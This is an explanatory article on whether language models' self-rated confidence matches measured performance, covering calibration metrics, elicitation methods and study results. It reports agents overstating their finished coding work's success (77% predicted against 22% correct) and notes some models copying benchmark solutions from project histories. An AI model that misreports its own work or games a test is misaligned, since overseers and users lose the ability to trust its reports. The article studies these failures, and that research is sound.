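# Do language models' self-ratings of their own competence match their measured performance?

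## What does it mean for a self-rating to match performance?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) that agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro rated finished programming work as 77% likely to be correct, on average, when only 22% of it was correct.

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text one fragment at a time. Chat assistants are language models. So are agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a file editor or a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer). Anyone can ask one of these systems, in ordinary language, how sure it is of an answer, whether it can do a job, or whether it has done it. Its reply, in numbers or words, is a self-rating. The natural comparison is with audited performance, meaning success established by a check that the model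 does not control.

Whether a model's confidence matches its performance matters because users often have little else to judge its answers by. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one gives low confidence on the 10% it gets wrong, a user can check those answers and trust the rest. If the other sounds equally sure of every answer, the user can't tell which ones to check. Developers seldom publish this comparison. The two researchers read the public technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of test scores but no measure of whether confidence matched correctness. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, and note that the older GPT-4 report did include such a measure.

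The methods are much older than language models. Glenn Brier published his score for probability forecasts in a weather journal in 1950, and by the 1970s psychologists were comparing people's confidence with their accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the image and text classifiers of the time were more accurate than their predecessors but worse at indicating how likely they were to be right. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined whether language models' confidence matches their accuracy in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

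### Kinds of self-rating

Self-ratings differ in scope. The narrowest cover a single answer, as when a model says it is 80% sure that Australia's capital is Canberra. Others cover a task, such as fixing a bug, where success depends on a chain of steps. A model can also estimate how many of a hundred test questions it answered correctly, or rate its general ability, such as how good it is at programming or how it compares with people.

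A model can rate itself accurately at one scope and inaccurately at another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who is convinced that she failed an exam she in fact passed. She is too certain of an estimate that is too low. Confidence ratings on single questions cannot reveal this pattern, because being too certain of an answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. Separating the two requires an estimate of the total score and a rating of how certain the model is of that estimate.

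It also matters when a model rates itself. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how people judge their own performance before, during and after a task, and researchers now ask models for ratings at all three points. The Anthropic researchers distinguished P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which a model gives without reference to any proposed answer, from P(True), the probability that an answer it has already proposed is correct. Agents can also be asked for ratings many times during a long task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked for a new estimate after every tool call, in tasks that allowed up to 70 calls, and another after the agent submitted its work.

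An estimate made before a task can rest only on how hard the task looks, while one made afterwards can draw on the work itself. The first helps someone decide whether to start, and the second whether to accept the work. This distinction is hard to maintain with reasoning models because they write out long hidden working before they respond, so one could solve a short task in full and then present the result as a prediction. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the allowance for hidden working to zero when they wanted true advance estimates on single-step tasks.

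A model's "self-rating" may come from a different agent than the one that did the work. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, one agent does the programming and another, running on the same model with its own instructions, estimates the chance of success. This tests how well the model can judge work done by another agent running on the same model, rather than whether a particular run can assess its own work.

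### What counts as an audit

The simplest way to measure performance is to check a model's answers against an answer key. Michael and colleagues did this for trivia, science and reading questions, comparing the option a model favoured with the correct one. Programming benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) mostly have the model change some code, then run tests on it that the model was not shown. SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark behind the 22% figure, takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes new tests for the requested feature and breaks nothing that worked before.

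Essays, research plans and other open-ended work have no answer key, so experts have to grade them. The usual measures work only with success or failure, so researchers have to choose a cut-off on the experts' scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that this loses important nuances.

For a few questions, the probability that an answer is correct is known. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval from such questions. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables give the chance of dying at each age, so adding up the chances across the window gives the true probability that the guess succeeds. Researchers can then compare a stated 70% with the true probability on a single question. An ordinary answer key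 would show only whether the guess was right or wrong, and either result is compatible with 70% being a good estimate. According to the life tables, the best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average.

Repeated runs can approximate this where no table exists. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Ten runs give a rough estimate of the model's success rate. If the true rate is 60%, the estimate will typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

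Self-ratings of general ability are the hardest to check, because no single test captures general ability. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains. Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer distinguish between strong models.

All of these checks can make mistakes. Suppose a hidden test wrongly fails one in ten correct solutions. A model that solves every task, and is certain that it has, will then appear overconfident by 10 percentage points solely because of the test's errors.

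This problem affects current coding results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, flagged 200 tasks as broken, while a panel of software engineers, five to a task, flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects'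 own records of past changes.

Faults on this scale still cannot fully explain the gap between the predicted 77% and the measured 22%. Even if 30% of the sampled tasks were broken and every one wrongly failed a good solution, the true success rate would be at most 52%, which is 25 points below the prediction. A gap of 10 or 15 points on the same benchmark would be much harder to interpret.

### Four measures, on ten tasks

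Two models attempt the same ten tasks, and each solves six. Model A rates every task at 60%. Model B rates the six tasks it solves at 95% and the four it fails at 75%. Which model's self-ratings match its performance better?

Suppose there are *N* tasks. On task *i*, the model states a confidence *cᵢ* between 0 and 1. The outcome *yᵢ* is 1 if the audit finds a success and 0 if it finds a failure.

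**The overconfidence gap** is mean stated confidence minus the measured success rate:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Model A has a gap of 0. Model B's mean confidence is 87% and its success rate is 60%, so its gap is +27 points. A negative gap would mean underconfidence. This measure can hide errors because those in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model that states 90% confidence on half its tasks and 50% on the rest, but solves 70% of each half, has a gap of 0 even though its confidence is 20 points too high on the first half and 20 points too low on the second.

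**Expected calibration error (ECE)** closes that loophole. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows: among all answers that a model gives with confidence *p*, a share *p* turn out right, whatever *p* is. Of a hundred predictions at 80%, eighty should be correct. No finite sample has enough cases at every possible value of *p*, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins and average the mismatch across them:

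$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B*ₘ is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is 0. Model B's confidence is 5 points too low on six tasks and 75 points too high on four, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33.

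The choice of bins affects the result. Putting all of Model B's ratings in one wide bin would lower its ECE to 0.27 with no change in the model. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins plus an eleventh for answers rated exactly 100%, while *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) avoids bins by using a smoothed version of the measure. Small samples also inflate ECE. A bin with a single answer rated 60% has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%, so its error is at least 40 points even if the answer really had a 60% chance of being correct.

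**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Model A scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. Model B scores (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.75²) / 10, or about 0.227, which is slightly better.

The Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to misstate its estimate. If the real chance of success is *q* and a model states *p*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second term depends only on *q* and is largest when *q* is 0.5, so Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are not directly comparable.

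The score can also be split into parts, which *EpiCaR* (2026) lists as calibration, resolution and uncertainty. With answers in groups of equal confidence, the sum is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

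where group *k* holds *n*ₖ answers at confidence *c*ₖ, ȳₖ is the success rate in that group, and ȳ is the success rate overall. Resolution is the extent to which success rates differ between groups. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model succeeds, and is 0.24 for both models. Model A has no calibration error and no resolution, so it is left with the full 0.24. Model B has a resolution of 0.24, the most it could have, and cancels that term completely; its 0.227 is calibration error and nothing else. The two Brier scores are almost equal for opposite reasons.

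**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong prediction at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with half credit for ties:

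$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here *c*⁺ is the confidence on a random success and *c*⁻ the confidence on a random failure. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Model A's confidence is tied in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Model B's confidence is higher on the success in all 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change it. It is also noisy when there are few successes. With 100 tasks and a 35% success rate, Kaddour and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.62 for one set of ratings, with a 95% interval from 0.50 (no discrimination) to 0.75 (a fair amount).

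### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration means correcting a model's stated probabilities with a formula fitted to its past results. The crudest method is histogram binning, which replaces each rating with the model's past success rate on tasks it rated in that range. Guo and colleagues also describe Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and isotonic regression, which fits a staircase that never falls. These methods leave the model unchanged, but they need a separate set of audited results to fit the formula, and they depend on future tasks resembling those in the set.

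Suppose Model B's ratings and results on its ten tasks are typical of it. It succeeded whenever it rated itself 95% and failed whenever it rated itself 75%, so the formula turns 95% into 100% and 75% into 0%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | +27 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.227 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

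No formula can improve Model A's ratings. All ten are 60%, so any formula would turn them into ten identical numbers, and 60% is already the best single number to use.

The formula uses only the rating, so two tasks with the same rating receive the same corrected rating, and no correction of this type can separate a success from a failure when both had the same rating. If the formula always increases with the rating, it also keeps differently rated tasks in the same order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. However, a staircase-shaped formula can create new ties and so shift the AUROC slightly, and a formula that is allowed to decrease can reverse an ordering that was consistently backwards.

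Published results show the same split between calibration and discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the ratings that GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, gave to finished work. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, which is close to perfect. But Platt scaling keeps ratings in the same order, so it could not raise their AUROC of 0.58. Because the ratings barely separated good work from bad, the corrected ratings for both must be near the model's 35% success rate. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), isotonic regression cut the ECE of a research assistant's confidence scores from 0.325 to 0.164, while a measure of how well the scores separated errors from correct answers barely changed (0.079 to 0.076, where lower is better). In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning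 Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) estimated from a model's partial working whether its final answer would be right, and found that the two properties moved in opposite directions. On one set of competition mathematics problems, their simplest method improved the Brier score by 0.18 over a moving-average baseline, but its AUROC was 0.11 below that of the best standard alternative.

So Model B is worse calibrated than Model A but far more useful once its ratings are recalibrated. Suppose each solved task earns a dollar and each failed attempt costs one. A sensible agent then attempts any task it rates above 50%. Model A attempts all ten tasks and makes two dollars, as does Model B with its raw ratings. After recalibration, Model B attempts only the six tasks it can solve and makes six dollars.

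Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, by contrast, consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in service, because AUROC doesn't measure whether ratings match actual success rates. Their objection holds for users who take a rating at face value. Someone who accepts any work rated above 70% will accept all four of Model B's failures, and someone with a new kind of task has no past results to show that a 75% rating from Model B predicts failure. Model B's advantage helps only users who keep and use audited records.

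A model's self-ratings can match its performance in two ways. They can be at the right level, so that the model succeeds on six in ten of the tasks it rates at 60%, or in the right order, so that the tasks it solves get higher ratings than the tasks it fails. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call these metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. In their example, the older model GPT-3.5 was clearly overconfident on multiple-choice questions but still had an AUROC of 0.778. Anyone who claims that a model does or does not know its own competence has to state which of the two they tested, because one experiment can support both answers. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its success rate, but that most could predict better than chance which tasks they would solve.

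## How are self-ratings elicited, and does the method change the answer?

Researchers can get a self-rating by asking a model for one, by having it judge or compare answers, or by computing one from its behaviour. The method affects how high the ratings are and how they rank, even when the answers stay the same.

### Asking for a number

The most direct way to elicit a self-rating is to ask for a number along with the answer. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and "provide a score between 0 and 1" for their confidence. The request can also come in a second message, as in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the prompt "Provide the probability that your guess is correct."

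These numbers are often high and repetitive. Shrivastava and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions across 12 datasets. Small models' ratings vary even less. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that have been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests and please raters) report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

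Models can state their confidence in words instead of numbers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) let models choose from phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely", then converted the phrases into probabilities in two ways. One conversion used a survey of 123 people. The other, a form of recalibration, used how often the model had been right when it chose that phrase. For GPT-3.5 on science exam questions, the ECE was 0.166 with the survey and 0.064 with recalibration.

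Tian and colleagues got an equally low ECE without past results by asking for several guesses and a probability for each. They took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. On the same science questions, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.234 with one guess, 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. A measure of how well the ratings ranked the answers hardly improved, rising from 0.744 to 0.763.

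For a multiple-choice question, researchers can ask a model how likely each option is to be correct. The probabilities should add up to 100%, but they may not if the model rates each option in a separate request. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, filled in each of four options in turn as the model's answer and asked "how confident are you that your answer is correct?" They also tried a verbal scale and a true-or-false question. The four ratings added up to an average of 198% to 315%, depending on the method.

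### Judging a proposed answer: P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, introduced both P(True) and P(IK). To get P(True), the researchers sampled an answer from the model, showed the model the question again with that answer, and asked: "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a fragment of text) before it produces one. The researchers used the probability of "(A)" as the rating, so the model didn't have to write a number.

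Some of the probability usually falls on tokens other than the two verdicts, and researchers handle this differently. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* ignores the remainder and rescales:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of "True" without rescaling it so that "True" and "False" sum to 100%. If a model puts 60% on "True", 20% on "False" and 20% on other tokens, its rating is 60%, compared with 75% after rescaling.

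The largest model Anthropic tested, with 52 billion parameters, was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt. Its P(True), the probability it gave that its own answer was correct, was usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, though the examples improved the overall level of the ratings more than their ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. Models had more trouble judging their own answers than options written by people.

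Most of these models had no chat training, and later results are mixed. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was better calibrated on trivia questions when it stated a number (ECE 0.068) than with P(True) (0.164). They had no access to token probabilities, so they estimated P(True) by repeatedly sampling the model's verdict. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared P(True) with the average likelihood of the answer's tokens for small models on science questions. P(True) had the better Brier score for both Phi-2 (0.204 against 0.269, with the better of two prompts) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B (0.360 against 0.427). But the DeepSeek model's ratings still scored worse than rating every answer at 50%, which would give 0.25.

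### Predicting before answering: P(IK) and answer-free estimates

For P(IK), the model sees only the question. The Anthropic researchers first asked it, "With what confidence could you answer this question?" Early results disappointed them, so they trained the model to give the estimate through an extra output. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the training target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two thirds.

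On new trivia questions the estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. They transferred unevenly to other tasks. The AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on Lambada, a test of completing passages, where the model gave low estimates for every passage. Training on four types of task, including Lambada, raised the Lambada AUROC to 0.853.

An accurate P(IK) may only reflect how hard the question is for any model, so it doesn't prove self-knowledge. The researchers examined this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that the estimates contain at least a little information about the particular model.

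Users can get an advance estimate without training anything. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. They gave a model ten questions, asked it to "estimate how many you can answer correctly", and had it answer the questions in a separate request. They compared this with a quiz-style prompt, in which the model answers the ten questions and estimates how many it got right in the same reply. Both prompts produce a count out of ten, so they differ mainly in whether the model answers the questions while estimating.

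| Average ECE over nine sets of science questions | Quiz-style | Answer-free |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.247 | 0.145 |

These averages are calculated from the nine individual results for each model. The paper's table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude, so the 58% reduction in ECE it reports for GPT-4o, relative to an ordinary stated number, is Claude's. GPT-4o's reduction is 43%.

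Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging confidence. The answer-free method helps mainly on hard questions, where the models were most overconfident. On college biology, where Llama 3 was right 90% of the time, its ECE rose from 0.014 with an ordinary stated number to 0.171 with the answer-free method. The method also gives one figure for ten questions, so it can't show which of them the model will get wrong.

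### Token probabilities and repeated samples

Researchers can also compute a rating without asking for one. If a question has lettered options, they can read off the probability the model gives each letter. Anthropic's largest models were well calibrated by this method in 2022. The method is harder to use on free-form answers, because a model that is certain who the first US president was may still split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington".

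Instruction tuning makes these probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight (downloadable) models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In their normal chat format, the tuned models were more accurate, but their ECE was 0.158 higher on average. The smallest Gemma 3 model's ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421.

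Tian and colleagues concluded that users of chat models should ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In their tests, stated confidence often had half the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer's probability, which they estimated from ten samples. Other researchers disagree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours token probabilities on less common questions and another that favours agreement among samples. It found that which method does better can depend on how researchers measure each one, even when the answers are identical.

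Measuring agreement among samples needs no special prompt. Researchers ask the model the same question several times and count matching answers, so seven matches out of ten become a rating of 70%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable. On 50 competition mathematics problems, asking for stated confidence produced a readable rating in only three cases.

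### Three methods on the same trivia questions

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) compared stated confidence, P(True) and agreement in DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, using 100 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Each model gave an answer with a confidence rating, judged that answer in a second request, and then answered the question three more times. P(True) in this study is a number that the model reported, rather than one calculated from token probabilities.

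| Method | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True), as reported | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for both models and was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. P(True) was slightly better at this ranking for Sonnet, but it was too low for DeepSeek, averaging 78% when 91% of the answers were right.

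Agreement was the worst method at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers matched the wrong one. An error with full agreement can at best tie with a correct answer, so even if all of DeepSeek's correct answers had full agreement, its AUROC could not exceed (5 + 4 × 0.5) / 9, or 0.78. Three samples also allow only four possible scores, which makes ties common. More samples would break some ties but would not help with a mistake the model makes every time.

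With so few errors, a single answer can change the figures substantially. One more wrong answer from DeepSeek, given with higher confidence than any of its correct ones, would have lowered the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.956 to 0.86.

The researchers also had to correct the benchmark. They checked by hand every answer that had been marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when he won eight. They also dropped a question about the disputed origin of French fries, which left 99. Measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet, and both models looked better calibrated as a result. The researchers checked only apparent errors, so a wrong answer that matched a mistake in the key still counted as correct.

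Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the wording of the request. In one new prompt, they asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the probability of being incorrect and subtracted it from 100%. Ratings differed from the original P(True) by 4 to 8 points on average. If a user trusted answers rated above 80% and checked the rest, switching to one of these equivalent prompts would reverse that decision for 4% to 9% of answers.

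### Whose answer the model thinks it is rating

Ratings also depend on who appears to have given the answer. Chat models receive a conversation with markers that separate the user's messages from their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the model's message or in the user's, then asked for a rating.

Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. On MMLU, the average difference in confidence across six open-weight models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) was 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with a stated percentage and 26.8 with a verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The difference varied a lot between models. With a stated percentage, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and less than 2 for the larger Llama.

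Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would produce the opposite effect. The researchers interpret the result as a model treating the fact that it gave an answer as evidence for that answer, since otherwise it would have given a different one. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), so the position of the answer may not explain the whole effect.

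Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. On MMLU, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.098 to 0.261 on average, depending on the method. The models rated all four options, three of which are always wrong, so anything that lowers ratings across the board would tend to reduce the error. But ECE also fell by 0.063 to 0.181 when the researchers removed the options and used open-ended questions, so the benefit doesn't come only from the multiple-choice design.

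### Asking about something other than confidence

It may be easier for a model to compare two questions than to place one on a scale. Shrivastava and colleagues showed models pairs of questions with the answers they had given, and asked: "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" They matched each question against several random others and turned the results into scores. One of their scoring methods was Elo, the rating system for chess players. Every question starts with a score of 1,000. If questions *i* and *j* have scores *sᵢ* and *sⱼ*, the predicted chance that the model prefers *i* is

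$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_j - s_i)/K}}$$

where *K* is a constant that controls how fast scores change. If *i* wins, its score rises by *K*(1 − *P*) and the score of *j* falls by the same amount, so an unexpected win moves the scores more than an expected one.

Researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy after dropping the least confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. Pairwise comparisons of confidence beat directly stated confidence scores by 3.5% on average, and beat a method that combines 15 sampled answers and ratings by 1.7%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairwise comparison did slightly worse than the sampling method. The scores it produces rank answers by confidence but don't give the probability that each is right.

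*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) collected other self-ratings besides confidence from twelve models on 38 tasks, in areas such as coding, mathematics, translation and moral reasoning. After each response, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: its confidence, effort, understanding, ability and self-esteem, how pleasant the task was, and how relevant the task was to its goals. The researchers treated a low effort rating as a prediction of success.

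Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted success better than ratings of confidence did. The best single rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence on average, depending on the difficulty of the tasks and whether the models were open or proprietary. This somewhat exaggerates the advantage, because the researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results. Effort was most useful on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability were more useful for recalling facts. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added little.

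Effort also had the lowest calibration error of the competence ratings, but this is harder to interpret because it depends on how researchers convert an effort rating, such as 3 out of 10, into a probability of success. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, which is more informative because it shows that the ratings reflect something about the model as well as the task.

Difficulty ratings were much worse at predicting models' errors in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). More than 20 models rated medical licensing, English reading and SAT questions, and later answered them. A prompt for such a rating might read, "How hard is this question for students, from 0 to 100?" If a model's ratings predicted its own errors, it would rate the questions it got wrong as harder. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing, and GPT-5 had the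 highest, at 0.67.

Li and colleagues conclude that models lack introspection, but their experiment did not test this directly. The models saw the correct answers and rated how difficult the questions were for human students. Questions that are hard for students can be easy for models. More than nine in ten of the models solved 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students. A model could therefore judge student difficulty perfectly and still predict its own errors with an AUROC near 0.5. The result shows that difficulty for people is a poor substitute for a model's rating of its own chances of answering correctly.

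### Letting the model decline

A model can also express doubt by refusing to answer, for example when the prompt says "Answer the question, or abstain if you expect to be wrong." Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried this on their harder tasks, sometimes asking the model to reflect on its confidence, effort or ability first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it answered. This rose to 35.2% when it first considered its confidence, 39.4% when it considered effort, and 41.5% when it considered confidence, effort and ability together. Abstaining at random would have left the figure near 28%, so Claude abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong.

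Gemini 3 Flash improved from 52.4% to 53.2% at best. The ratings it gave before answering helped predict its errors, but it seldom acted on them. A model's decision to answer therefore depends on its willingness to decline as well as its estimate of success, so a poor record of abstaining doesn't show that the estimate is poor.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it gives | What it requires |
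|---|---|---|
| Stated number, or several guesses | A probability per answer | Ordinary chat access |
| P(True) | A probability per answer | Token probabilities, or a sampled or written substitute |
| Trained P(IK) | A probability per question | Ability to train the model, plus graded answers |
| Answer-free estimate | An expected score for a batch | Ordinary chat access |
| Token probabilities | A probability per option or answer | Token probabilities |
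| Agreement among samples | A share of matching answers | Several runs per question |
| Pairwise comparison | An order | A batch of questions and many comparisons |
| Rated effort, ability or difficulty | An order | Ordinary chat access |
| Answer or abstain | One decision per question | Ordinary chat access |

No single method brings the overall level of self-ratings closest to measured performance on every set of questions. Simply asking for a number worked best on the 2026 trivia questions, which the models mostly got right. On harder questions, where stated numbers tend to be too high, asking for several guesses or for an estimate without an answer brought older models' ratings closer to their actual performance. Presenting the answer as the user's also lowers inflated ratings, an effect researchers have seen in a more recent model, GPT-5.2.

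Stated confidence and P(True) both ranked answers well on trivia, and which was better depended on the model. Effort looks more promising for reasoning tasks. Pairwise comparison can improve on direct ratings when there is a batch of questions. The order of the ratings matters more than their absolute level if they can be recalibrated.

Ordinary users can't use many methods of estimating confidence because they lack access to the model's internal data. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods, and 16 of them needed token probabilities or other internal data, which closed models such as Claude do not provide. A user with only a chat window can still ask for a number, an effort rating or an advance estimate, and can repeat the question to see whether the answer changes. The TriviaQA results suggest asking for a number first, which also takes the least effort, and using the same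 wording each time.

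## Does stated confidence match accuracy on questions with known answers?

On average, language models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, but the gap depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues put six sets of questions to 11 models. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. The models' average confidence in the answers they favoured was 88%, and 79% of those answers were right.

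The researchers do not explain how they weighted the six sets in these averages. If every question counts equally, their results for each model average 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 9 points in both the reported averages and these recalculated ones.

Five of the 11 were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the other six were chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. All date from 2024 and 2025, so the study covers an older generation of systems.

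### Easy and hard question sets

The average gap of 9 points combines overconfidence on some sets with underconfidence on others. These figures average the separate results for the 11 models:

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
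| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

On the two easiest sets, 10 of the 11 models were underconfident. The most underconfident was o3, which got 98% of the SAT reading questions right but had an average confidence of 76%. The exception was the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was slightly overconfident on both sets.

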